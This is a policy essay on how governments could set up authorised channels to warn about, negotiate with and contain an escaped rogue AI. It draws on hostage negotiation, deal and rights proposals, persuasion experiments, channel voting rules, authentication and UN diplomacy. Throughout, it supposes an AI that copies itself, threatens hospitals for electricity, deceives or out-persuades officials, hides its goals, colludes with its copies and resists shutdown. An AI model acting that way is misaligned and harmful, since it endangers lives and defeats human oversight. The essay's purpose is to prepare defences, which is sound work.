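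Bilder sees no immediate need for a treaty on extraterrestrials, partly because contact is a remote prospect. He warns that a treaty with few ratifications could weaken the existing principles, and prefers a General Assembly declaration. That reason for waiting is much weaker for AI, but his warning still applies. A declaration that most countries supported would give an envoy more standing than a treaty that the main AI powers had refused to sign.

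### Should anyone negotiate at all?

The case for refusing to negotiate is strong. If an AI gets a month of electricity by threatening a hospital, it learns that threats work, and so does every later AI that reads about it. While officials discuss terms, the AI can make more copies of itself. It may also be better at bargaining than they are, since AI systems have already persuaded people better than human experts did in experiments. If nobody can check whether the AI will keep its word, a concession may achieve nothing.

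The objection is most convincing when containment is quick and the AI can threaten little. Offering terms to OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would have made no sense, because the company could simply stop the tests. The objection is weaker if the AI already controls something that people's lives depend on and responders can't take it back for several hours. Officials who refuse even to ask for the AI's demands may then miss an easy way to keep patients alive until engineers restore manual control.

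A government can refuse to make concessions and still talk. In 2015, the Obama administration confirmed that the United States would make no concessions to hostage-takers, but said that officials could still communicate with them. A similar policy for a rogue AI would let an authorised person ask for proof of control or request more time, without giving anyone false comfort, while staff looked for the machines running it. Any promises would need a separate decision.

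Police forces already separate those roles. New York City's police developed modern hostage negotiation in the early 1970s, after the killing of Israeli athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics. A maxim of the field is that negotiators don't command and commanders don't negotiate. A negotiator who can't grant a demand can truthfully say that she has to ask, which gains time. The commander hasn't spent hours listening to the hostage-taker, so is less likely to be swayed when deciding. Another officer usually sits beside the negotiator to take notes and notice when she is losing her detachment.

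This separation would be even more valuable against a persuasive AI. The people with authority to make concessions should never read its messages. They should receive a short summary, and somebody who hasn't taken part in the conversation should check it against the full record. The negotiator shouldn't know when the shutdown will happen, so that she can't reveal it. She might then mislead the AI unintentionally, which would damage trust in later promises, but leaking the time would do more immediate harm.

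The commander must still coordinate both efforts. During the 1993 siege of a religious group's compound near Waco, Texas, FBI negotiators persuaded 35 people to leave. FBI tactical commanders also cut the electricity and played loud noise at night, sometimes soon after the group had released people. Those inside could reasonably conclude that they were being punished for cooperating. The siege ended in a fire, and 76 people died. In a rogue AI emergency, several governments would make the containment decisions, so there would be no single commander. The envoy would have to answer to a small group from the countries where the machines were, and that group would decide together what she could offer and when to cut the power.

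Police negotiators play for time because a person in a surrounded building gets tired and hungry, but delay probably won't weaken a rogue AI in the same way. An AI doesn't tire, and unless responders have cut it off from the network, it may become harder to contain with every hour. Playing for time makes sense only if responders are containing the AI faster than it is spreading. An envoy should therefore have a deadline from the start, and the search for copies should continue throughout the talks.

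### Why neither side would believe the other

Suppose the AI is willing to give up its servers in return for a promise that people will run it again later, under supervision. It would have to surrender first, and then it could no longer punish anyone for breaking the promise, while people would have good reason to delete it. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes described the same problem between humans in 1651, arguing that without a power that can enforce agreements, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow.

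A simple calculation shows how much the AI would need to trust a promised reward. Suppose it values complete success at 100 and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of achieving it by continuing to evade capture, so evasion is worth 10. If it values the reward at 20 and believes that people will keep their word with probability q, the offer is worth 20 × q, and the AI should accept only if q is above 50 per cent. Effective containment makes the offer more attractive by lowering the chance of escape. If that chance falls to 2 per cent, evasion is worth 2, and q needs to be above only 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that pressure and negotiation can support each other if the AI understands both.

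The AI would have particular reasons to be sceptical of any offer. Developers routinely test models in fictional situations, so it may not know whether the offer is real. A newly elected government may not feel bound by its predecessor's promise to a machine that attacked a hospital. Even a sincere envoy couldn't guarantee that no country or hacker would delete the AI after it surrendered.

People would have at least as many doubts about the AI. They couldn't inspect its goals reliably, and it might have no property that a court could seize. It might not be able to speak for its own copies, just as the agents that refused to attack Hugging Face could not speak for the rest. A promise from one copy in Dublin might not bind a copy in Singapore that had spent three days pursuing its own plans. Before asking who speaks for humanity, an envoy should ask the AI what it can stop, and make it prove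 this by restoring one hospital system.

Both sides can reduce the risk by exchanging things in small steps. The AI could hand over one ward's computers in return for another hour of electricity, then repeat the exchange. If either side cheats, the other loses only what it gave in that step. But this works badly for anything that can't be divided, such as the location of the last hidden copy. It also keeps a dangerous system running until the exchange ends, so the value of this approach depends on what else the AI can do in that time.

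### Bargains that a court could enforce

Some researchers think the trust problem should be solved before an AI has any reason to escape. The most developed proposal is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the lawyer Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They begin with an advanced AI whose goals people don't share. People would want to switch it off or change its goals, and the AI would want to prevent them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other chooses, but conflict leaves both worse off than peace.

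Salib and Goldstein would change the incentives by giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue over wrongful harm. Companies already have these rights without being human. A right against needless harm alone, like the protection animals receive, would have little effect because it gives neither side much to gain from cooperation. Contracts would allow many small trades, and the prospect of future trade would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

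In the standard model of repeated games, honest trade can last if another round is likely enough. If each side gains 1 unit from every honest trade, or 5 units from cheating once and ending trade, and the chance of another round is always δ, then honest trade is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). This exceeds 5 when δ is above 0.8. If cheating means permanent victory and is worth 1,000 units, δ must be above 0.999 for honest trade to be worth more.

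For a rogue AI that expects engineers to find it within days, δ is low, so even generous terms may not make it honest. Legal rights are therefore much more useful for preventing an escape than for ending one. An AI that can earn and keep something lawfully has less reason to escape, but an envoy can't create courts, property registers and a record of kept promises in the middle of a crisis.

Salib and Goldstein argue that even a much more capable AI could gain from trading with humans. They rely on comparative advantage, the economic principle that a party can gain from trade even with someone who is worse at everything, because its own time is better spent on what it does best. The principle holds, but it doesn't guarantee large gains. An AI might still value the land and electricity that people use more than anything people could sell it.

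Property rights could also make the danger worse. An AI with money can lawfully rent servers and hire people, both of which containment is supposed to prevent. A supporter could reply that property gives courts something to take away when the AI causes damage, and that governments already limit what companies may own. Those limits would have to be strict for a system that can copy itself, since a million copies could each open a bank account. The rights are also credible only if the legislature that grants them can be trusted to uphold them. It would be less tempted to break its promise to one AI, though, if thousands of other AIs and the businesses that traded with them would notice.

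Smaller bargains avoid some of these problems. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider offers to AIs that have hidden goals but are still too weak to take over. The developer would promise the AI a reward for revealing its goals or doing honest work on safety. This could give people an early warning they would otherwise never receive. The AI would still have to believe the offer, so developers would need a reputation for telling models the truth whenever they claimed to be doing so.

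A company can keep some promises without anyone else's cooperation. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A model that expects to be stored rather than deleted may have slightly less reason to resist a shutdown. The promise carries some risk, because stored weights could be stolen.

### A seat at the table

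A more ambitious idea is to bring AI systems into international institutions as participants. Ziesche (2019), a researcher who had worked for the UN, examined the opportunities and risks of this in *AI & Global Governance*, a blog post for the United Nations University. Ziesche distinguished a future in which people decide what rights AIs should have from one in which AIs are powerful enough to dictate the rules.

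He argues for a seat partly on practical grounds. AIs might help to correct the failings of human decision-makers, who reason badly in predictable ways, think in short political cycles and put national interests first. He gives the lack of drastic action on climate change as an example. He also argues that regimes which excluded whole communities of people were eventually overthrown, and that AIs may soon form such a community. He therefore wants institutions to consider whether non-human entities with moral status could join existing multilateral frameworks.

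The historical argument is weaker than the practical one. Excluded people had interests that others could recognise and a moral claim that didn't depend on their strength, but nobody yet knows whether AI systems have such interests. Ziesche himself warns that an AI smarter than people might cooperate at first and turn on them once it was strong enough, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". He also notes the opposing view, that people should keep AI out of governance now to prevent AI totalitarianism later.

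Ziesche was writing about ordinary governance. If institutions gave a well-tested AI a limited advisory role that people could still withdraw, they would learn something about how far to trust such systems. But giving a seat to an AI that had already escaped and was threatening hospitals would reward the escape.

An envoy might still want an AI adviser to detect manipulation or predict how the rogue AI would respond. An adviser built on the same model as the rogue AI might share its goals or cooperate with it, as OpenAI's agents cooperated with each other. A model from a different developer, with no direct connection to the rogue AI and no ability to send messages itself, would be safer.

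## Would one channel be safer than several?

One channel would be safer for making promises to a rogue AI and several would be safer for raising the alarm, though the number of channels matters less than how many people must agree before anyone acts. A single channel would stop governments from contradicting each other or striking separate deals, but it would give the AI one small group of officials to fool and one system to break.

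### Contradictory messages and separate deals

In the earlier example, copies of an escaped model are running in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil. If Ireland promises the AI another day of electricity and Singapore cuts the power an hour later, the AI has little reason to believe Ireland's next offer. Compute providers would also struggle if one government asked them to leave machines running as evidence while another wanted everything turned off. Even allies acting in good faith can contradict each other, as Japan and the United States did when they gave different advice about how far to stay from the Fukushima reactors.

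An AI could also exploit separate conversations by telling Singapore that Ireland had accepted its terms and telling Ireland that Singapore had. The two governments could expose the lie by sharing what they had been told. But each would still be tempted to make a separate deal, because an agreement that protected its own hospitals would please its voters even if it left the AI stronger elsewhere.

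Wartime allies have also been tempted to make separate deals. Britain, France and Russia promised each other in September 1914 not to make a separate peace, but Russia's new Bolshevik government made one in March 1918. On 1 January 1942, 26 governments made a similar promise in the Declaration by United Nations, from which the UN later took its name, and the main allies kept it. A pledge like this would remove much of the danger of separate deals without requiring all communication to go through one channel. Ireland and Singapore could both talk to the AI, provided neither could make a deal without the other signatories.

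### The unilateralist's curse

A single channel would also prevent some rash unilateral acts. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) examine situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. In one of their examples, 20 countries can each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one overestimates the benefits and goes ahead. The unilateralist's curse is that the most optimistic member's judgement determines whether the step is taken, even if the group's average judgement is sound.

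The model assumes that every party wants what is best for everyone. The step has a true value V, which nobody knows, and each party's estimate is V plus a random error. If V is negative, each party has some probability p of mistakenly judging it positive. The probability that at least one of N parties makes this mistake and acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one government acts is then about 40 per cent with three governments, 50 per cent with four and 97 per cent with 20. In a rogue AI emergency, the step might be making a concession to the AI or releasing untested software to hunt its copies.

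Parties can reduce the curse by sharing information or by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. In one version of the model, a party deciding by itself should act on any positive estimate, but each of four parties should wait for an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest member of the group decide, removes the bias towards action, although that member's own mistakes remain. An authorised channel could therefore help even if the officials running it were no wiser than anyone else. A majority vote does better because it also protects against one person's bad judgement.

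The same mathematics is also an argument against a channel that needs everyone's consent. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when any member can block a good step, and give the Security Council veto as an example. If a measure has a true value of +1 and the errors are as before, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of the five permanent members will mistakenly reject it, even if all five want only the common good.

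One objection to a single channel is that dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good by acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made some defiance useful in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises their concession about Ellsberg.

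The objection is persuasive for warnings. An employee who reports a loss of control when her company prefers to say nothing is acting alone, but other governments would want her to report it. If she is wrong, they can check and stand down. They may be unable to undo supplying a month of electricity or releasing software that copies itself. The curse is therefore a good reason to restrict who may make promises or take irreversible measures, but not who may raise the alarm.

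### How persuasive is an AI?

Whoever runs a single channel would face all of the AI's persuasive effort. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how they might fare. It reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, online survey participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had.

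The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for hours of research. After losing to the AI, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against it and reading what it would have written in their place. The table shows how many percentage points opinion shifted compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

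| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

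The AI's lead seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were poor at recognising false claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

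An authorised channel could use this result by delivering the AI's messages slowly and cutting each to about 50 words. These limits would have to apply to every conversation, because a minister who spoke to the AI privately would still receive its claims at full speed and length. Even with the limits, the AI would be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, so officials would still need to separate negotiators from decision-makers, as police forces do.

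Hackenburg and colleagues did not test negotiators, and their participants had no particular reason to resist. Someone who expects manipulation and has colleagues checking her work may do much better. The AI's lead was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). But a rogue AI could also use threats, forged voices and stolen personal information, none of which the experiments included. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that would be too late for an official who had already agreed to something.

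### Capture, failure and delay

Governments could also misuse a single channel. Interpol circulates notices about wanted suspects to police forces worldwide, and some governments have used these notices to pursue dissidents abroad. A government could similarly report a competitor's model as rogue in the hope that other countries would disconnect it. If only one body could confirm or dismiss such a report, governments would have a strong incentive to control its senior appointments.

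The AI may also learn how the channel works. The UN's scientific panel asked in September 2026 whether current safeguards would still work once agents could understand and plan around them, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. Officials can't keep every procedure secret if thousands of people in nearly 200 countries have to follow it. With a single channel, the AI would need to flood only one duty desk with false alarms.

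A simpler problem is that a single UN channel could be too slow. A Lawfare article describes a hypothetical case in which China learns that an AI from a third country's leading laboratory is accumulating wealth on stock markets and trying to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington might have only minutes to act together. A message that first goes through a UN office in New York or Geneva may arrive too late, so the two governments should contact each other directly and copy the UN channel. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum for the two countries, with regular meetings and a narrow scope, so that they can develop their own lines of communication before a crisis.

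### Why the decision rule matters more than the number

A rough calculation shows how several channels could be safer or more dangerous than one. Suppose each channel has a 10 per cent chance of being deceived by the AI and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of being out of service.

Suppose there are three channels, and the AI has a 10 per cent chance of deceiving each one, independently of the others. If any channel may make a promise, the AI has to deceive only one. The chance that all three resist is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, so the AI succeeds 27.1 per cent of the time. If two channels must agree, the AI has to deceive at least two. The chance that it deceives exactly two is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 per cent, and the chance that it deceives all three is 0.1 per cent, so it succeeds 2.8 per cent of the time. The chance that too few channels are working to make a decision can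 be calculated the same way.

| Arrangement | Chance that the AI obtains a promise by deception | Chance that too few channels are working |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10% | 10% |
| Three channels, any one may decide | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Three channels, two must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three channels, all must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Three of these arrangements use the same number of channels, yet the AI's chance of success ranges from 0.1 to 27.1 per cent. Adding channels under a sensible rule has a much smaller effect. With five channels, three of which must agree, the AI's chance of success falls from 2.8 to 0.9 per cent.

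The rule can also vary by function. Any channel should be able to send a warning on its own, since all three would be out of service only once in a thousand emergencies. Two should have to agree before anyone makes a promise to the AI, because a bad promise usually does more harm than no promise. Asking a provider to isolate a machine for an hour could need one channel's approval, and asking it to close a data centre could need two.

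All these figures assume that the channels fail independently, which they probably wouldn't. The same AI would be trying to deceive all three, perhaps with the same forged logs. In the persuasion experiments, the AI's lead held on all ten topics and in 45 of the 49 groups of participants that the researchers compared, which suggests that a single technique can work on very different people. Software has a similar weakness. In an experiment published in 1986 by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programs written separately by different people to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

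If every trick that deceives one channel deceives all of them, the AI's chance of success is 10 per cent under every rule in the table. If only half of each channel's 10 per cent risk comes from a trick that deceives all three, the two-channel rule fails 5.8 per cent of the time, about twice the rate given by the simple calculation.

The channels therefore need different staff, software and evidence, much as three orbit centres each checked the asteroid warning with their own calculations. One team could examine the developer's logs, another could examine the compute providers' records, and a third could avoid reading anything the AI had written. Each team should also record its judgement before hearing what the others concluded, since people who are unsure tend to follow a confident colleague.

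### Which functions depend on the weakest participant?

Channels can't make up for every missing participant, and some functions need more participants than others. In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) divides global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped to pay, into three kinds. "Single best efforts" need only one successful provider, "weakest links" depend on whoever contributes least, and "aggregate efforts" depend on everyone's combined contribution. *Book Review* (Anomaly, 2009) gives Barrett's examples: one country could deflect an asteroid for everybody, but eradicating polio requires success in every country. Protecting the ozone layer is an aggregate effort because most of the large polluters have to take part.

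Detecting a rogue AI is close to a "single best effort" problem, in which one good alarm can protect everyone. It therefore helps to have many people looking, but only if several parties can see the danger. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett describes how China kept the SARS outbreak secret while the disease spread abroad. The health regulations of the time required reports of only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. If only the developer holds an AI's logs, it could similarly leave other countries uninformed.

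Delivering the warning depends on the weakest participant, since a country whose point of contact doesn't answer remains unprotected. Containment also depends on the weakest participant if one surviving copy of the AI can restart the rest. While many copies are still running, containment depends more on the participants' combined effort, because each server that providers disconnect reduces the AI's computing power.

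Communication with the AI includes some tasks that one capable actor can do for everyone and others that depend on every actor. One capable negotiator could find out what the AI wants, but a refusal to make concessions is only as firm as the government most willing to give in. The same is true of public information. One team can write an accurate statement for everyone, but a single trusted official who repeats a false rumour can undo much of the statement's effect.

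A single channel is most useful where governments must refrain from something, such as making promises to the AI. It helps much less where countries lack the means to act. Barrett suggests a treaty may not suit weakest-link problems, because solving them requires everybody to take part. The Task Force's preface adds that eradicating smallpox may have depended on a pause in Sudan's civil war, which the World Health Organization could not have arranged. For rogue AI, paying for a night-shift duty officer in a poor country with a large data centre could reduce the danger more than another secure line between rich countries.

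With single best efforts, everyone may wait for somebody else to act. Econ Focus, the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Glenn Harrison found in experiments that free-riding could be especially pronounced in such cases. Three governments that notice the same suspicious traffic might each assume that another has reported it. The channel's rules should require all three to report, even though most of the reports will be duplicates.

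### Bengio's network of independent laboratories

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, has proposed spreading the defence against rogue AI across several institutions. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio (2023) argues that regulation will never be foolproof because some countries will have weak rules and some organisations will cut corners. He concludes that people also need countermeasures for an AI that escapes. He expects these to include defensive AI systems, since a rogue AI could be more capable than its human opponents.

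A network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies would develop the countermeasures. The laboratories would be independent of governments but mostly funded by them. Bengio distrusts commercial laboratories for this work because investors would want market share and secrecy from competitors. He also worries that a government acting alone might use the results for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set common standards, distribute some of the funding and computing power, and cooperate with a global body such as the UN.

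Bengio argues for having several laboratories because research advances faster when groups try different approaches and exchange their results. Several laboratories would also avoid a single point of failure, because if one accidentally created a rogue AI, or its country ceased to be a democracy, the others would have defensive systems of about equal capability.

The laboratories would share their research with each other but keep it secret from the public, so that a rogue AI couldn't study the defences. A leak from any one laboratory could therefore expose research shared by the others. If each of ten laboratories had an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 18 per cent. Sharing also makes the laboratories' defences more alike, so an attack that beat one might beat several. And each laboratory building powerful AI is another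 place where people could lose control of it. Bengio acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a defensive AI is safe.

His proposal also excludes China from the core network, although he expects its members to share some safety methods with every country. Researchers in democracies would have little direct knowledge of an AI that had escaped from a Chinese company.

Bengio's network would not replace an authorised channel, because the laboratories would have no duty to ring ministries or answer an email from the AI. They could supply the expert teams that the two-channel rule needs, with their own tools and no financial interest in the developer. A UN duty officer could send the same evidence to three laboratories and ask each for a separate opinion. It would be sensible to include at least one laboratory from outside the network, preferably in China, so that the experts did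 not all share the same assumptions.

### Proving that a message is genuine

People need to know who sent a warning before they judge it, and a familiar face is no longer enough to show that. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the apparent senior colleagues were all fake.

Governments could use digital signatures to authenticate messages. Each point of contact would hold a private key, a long secret number stored on a device that never connects to the internet. The device would calculate a signature from the key and the exact text of the message. Anyone with the matching public key could check the signature but not produce one, and the check would fail if even one word had changed. Officials would exchange public keys in person before any emergency. Each message would also need a serial number and a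 time, or the AI could record a genuine all-clear and send it again during the next crisis.

For the most serious messages, the system could require signatures from two officials in different places. Similarly, staff can use the master key that secures the internet's naming system only when at least three of seven appointed outsiders attend. Officials should also keep a printed list of telephone numbers and confirm an urgent request by calling the number on the list, never one in the message.

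Confirming governments' keys shouldn't depend on one authority. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, and the Dutch government had to replace the certificates on its own websites. If only a UN office could confirm governments' keys, someone who broke into that office could impersonate any of those governments. Governments should also exchange keys directly with their most important partners.

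A valid signature proves that somebody used the right key, but the message may still be wrong. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a genuine alert to phones across the state, warning of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same system. A deceived official could likewise sign a false account from the AI, so authentication doesn't remove the need for a second opinion.

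The public can't be expected to check cryptographic signatures, and phone alerts are not entirely secure. In 2019, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder showed they could send fake presidential alerts to nearby phones with fairly cheap radio equipment. People would be safer if they knew in advance that a real alert would come over both their phones and national radio, and that each bulletin would announce the time of the next one. An AI would then have to fake both systems at once.

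For public information, one central team could write and sign a single statement of the facts, which national agencies and journalists could check. National agencies should then broadcast it in their own languages, since people in Dublin are more likely to recognise the Irish broadcaster than a UN duty officer.

### Backup lines

Signatures don't help if the network is down or the AI controls it. In October 2021 a faulty configuration change disconnected Facebook's data centres for about six hours. It also disabled many of the internal tools the company's engineers would have used to fix the problem. Emergency lines can fail the same way if they run through the cloud services responders are trying to shut down.

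BlackBerry's *Out-of-Band Communications* makes this point about CI Fortify, the infrastructure guidance issued by American, Australian, British and other agencies. Under the guidance, operators should isolate vital systems so that essential services can continue, which raises the question of how staff will talk to each other once those systems are isolated. The question is a good one, although BlackBerry has an interest in the answer because it sells secure communications.

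CATALINK is an attempt to solve this problem for nuclear crises. The Institute for Security and Technology began the project in 2019 as an addition to the existing hotlines between nuclear-armed states. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) explains that it would use a permanently active global mesh network, in which many wirelessly connected devices pass messages to each other. If one device fails, the message takes another route. Emergency workers in Manhattan used mesh networks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 disabled the main communications there.

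CATALINK is still a concept. Steins reports that experts at a November 2024 workshop considered adding satellites in case a crisis damaged equipment on the ground. They warned that different countries' systems might fail to connect without common standards, and they wanted engineers from Russia and China to comment on the design. Input from both countries would be essential for an AI channel too, because a government is unlikely to rely on equipment it suspects a rival of bugging.

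A mesh network makes delivery more reliable, but it doesn't verify that messages are true, and an AI that took over enough of the devices could delay or block traffic. A capable AI might also attack the network's software. Governments should therefore keep a simpler backup, such as shortwave radio with printed code lists that diplomats have already delivered by hand. When the Moscow–Washington hotline began, each government took a similar precaution by using its embassy in the other's capital to deliver the paper tapes that held its encryption keys. Operators on both sides have also tested the line every hour, often by sending passages of literature, so that they find faults before a president needs to send a message.

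## Would the major powers accept it?

The United States and China would probably accept a UN channel that only carried warnings. Neither is likely to accept one that could order a shutdown or stop the two governments from dealing with each other directly. The best evidence is that in September 2026 both spoke in the Security Council about the risks of advanced AI, and within days they agreed on an incident channel outside the UN.

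### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Britain held the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. AI also came up in 128 of the 194 statements at that session's General Assembly debate, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

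France called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, which would make AI a matter for the Council. The argument applies better to people misusing AI than to an AI that escapes. If an AI did escape, a government would still have to persuade the Council that the escape itself threatened the peace.

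A day earlier, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI and that his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice, Arab News reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also opposed global control of AI in the Council. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future, and that each country's own representatives should make its laws. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he also said nobody can govern a technology they don't understand, and that the Council should help countries share best practices and build their own expertise.

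Kratsios's objections apply much more to making rules than to passing on information. A UN duty officer who forwards a list of suspect network addresses isn't regulating anyone and doesn't need to understand the model better than its developer does. Kratsios also listed clearinghouses for coordinating security fixes among his government's achievements, so the administration evidently sees some value in exchanging information about threats.

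But he also warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and a modest channel could look like the first step. Such drift does happen. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up a protocol in 1997 that gave it much wider access to information and sites, but only in countries that accepted the protocol. A UN channel could offer Washington the same protection if its mandate said that no new duty would bind a state without its consent.

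Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. This is much closer to Truby's proposal than anything the American delegation said, but it is only an endorsement in principle. It doesn't commit China to answering emergency calls at any hour or letting foreigners examine a Chinese developer's model.

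Fu also had commercial reasons to favour international rules. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he attacked attempts by "certain major Powers" to keep their technological lead through monopoly, and argued that rival technology blocs would produce incompatible standards. A country that is behind has more to gain from rules that restrain the leader. If Chinese companies took the lead, international oversight might appeal less to Beijing and more to Washington.

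Barrot wanted an international framework for regulation. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, spoke of testing models, letting governments see what companies are doing, and strengthening defences so that AI incidents do less damage. He also promised to work towards a single set of global principles and standards (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A warning channel would fit both positions, though neither minister offered to give up his country's veto.

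Britain chose the G20, the forum of large economies that it will chair in 2027, as the main place to pursue this. The Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered at the General Assembly to lead the effort. On 30 November he proposed a Manchester Compact with four guardrails: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and reporting of incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) makes clear that the compact is a proposal and that he still needs other governments' support.

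The G20 has the advantage that the United States and China both belong to it and no member has a formal veto, but it has no power to bind anyone. Of the countries in the example of the escaped Californian model, Brazil is a member, Ireland takes part only through the European Union, and Singapore attends only when invited. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing loss of control but needs American and Chinese support. British diplomacy may bring the two governments together, but it can't supply the information about American and Chinese models that a channel would carry.

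### What the companies and Bengio asked for

The two chief executives wanted more international systems and agreements than the American government did. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, accurate systems to report and classify AI incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share information about new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted a way for states to verify each other's commitments and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports these requests.

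Amodei's notification system and Altman's secure channels overlap heavily with the warning function of an authorised channel, but neither man was asking for a body that could switch off his company's servers. Their requests also commit them to little while no such system exists. A better test would be whether they agreed to deadlines and named a duty officer, which they could do without waiting for a treaty.

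*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* argued that developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe before they train it and again before they deploy it. Bengio also wanted licences and liability insurance for the most advanced AI, as in aviation and nuclear energy, and a common definition of AI incidents with a shared way to report them. Governments could agree on the definition and the reporting without agreeing on licences. They would be wise to separate the two, because Washington's objection to a global regulator is directed at licensing.

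Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, which record each step an agent took. These would be very useful to responders, but long. Stanciuc reports that his company counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. A trace could also contain passwords, personal data and clues about how a developer builds its agents, so the channel should treat it as sensitive.

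Delangue had another reason to want cooperation between the United States and China. The Indian Express reported that he told the Council his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted. A response limited to one country's companies might therefore lack the best available tool.

### What the UN's panel and Dialogue may do

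The UN has two new bodies for AI, and neither was designed for emergencies. The General Assembly gave the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI the job of assessing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, publish an annual report and can add shorter topical briefs. Their findings may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel can't demand a developer's logs, declare an emergency or tell a government to act.

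The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others compare experience. Its co-chairs write a summary, but it makes no binding decisions. The Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI may deal only with non-military AI, so neither would have a mandate to discuss an escaped military system.

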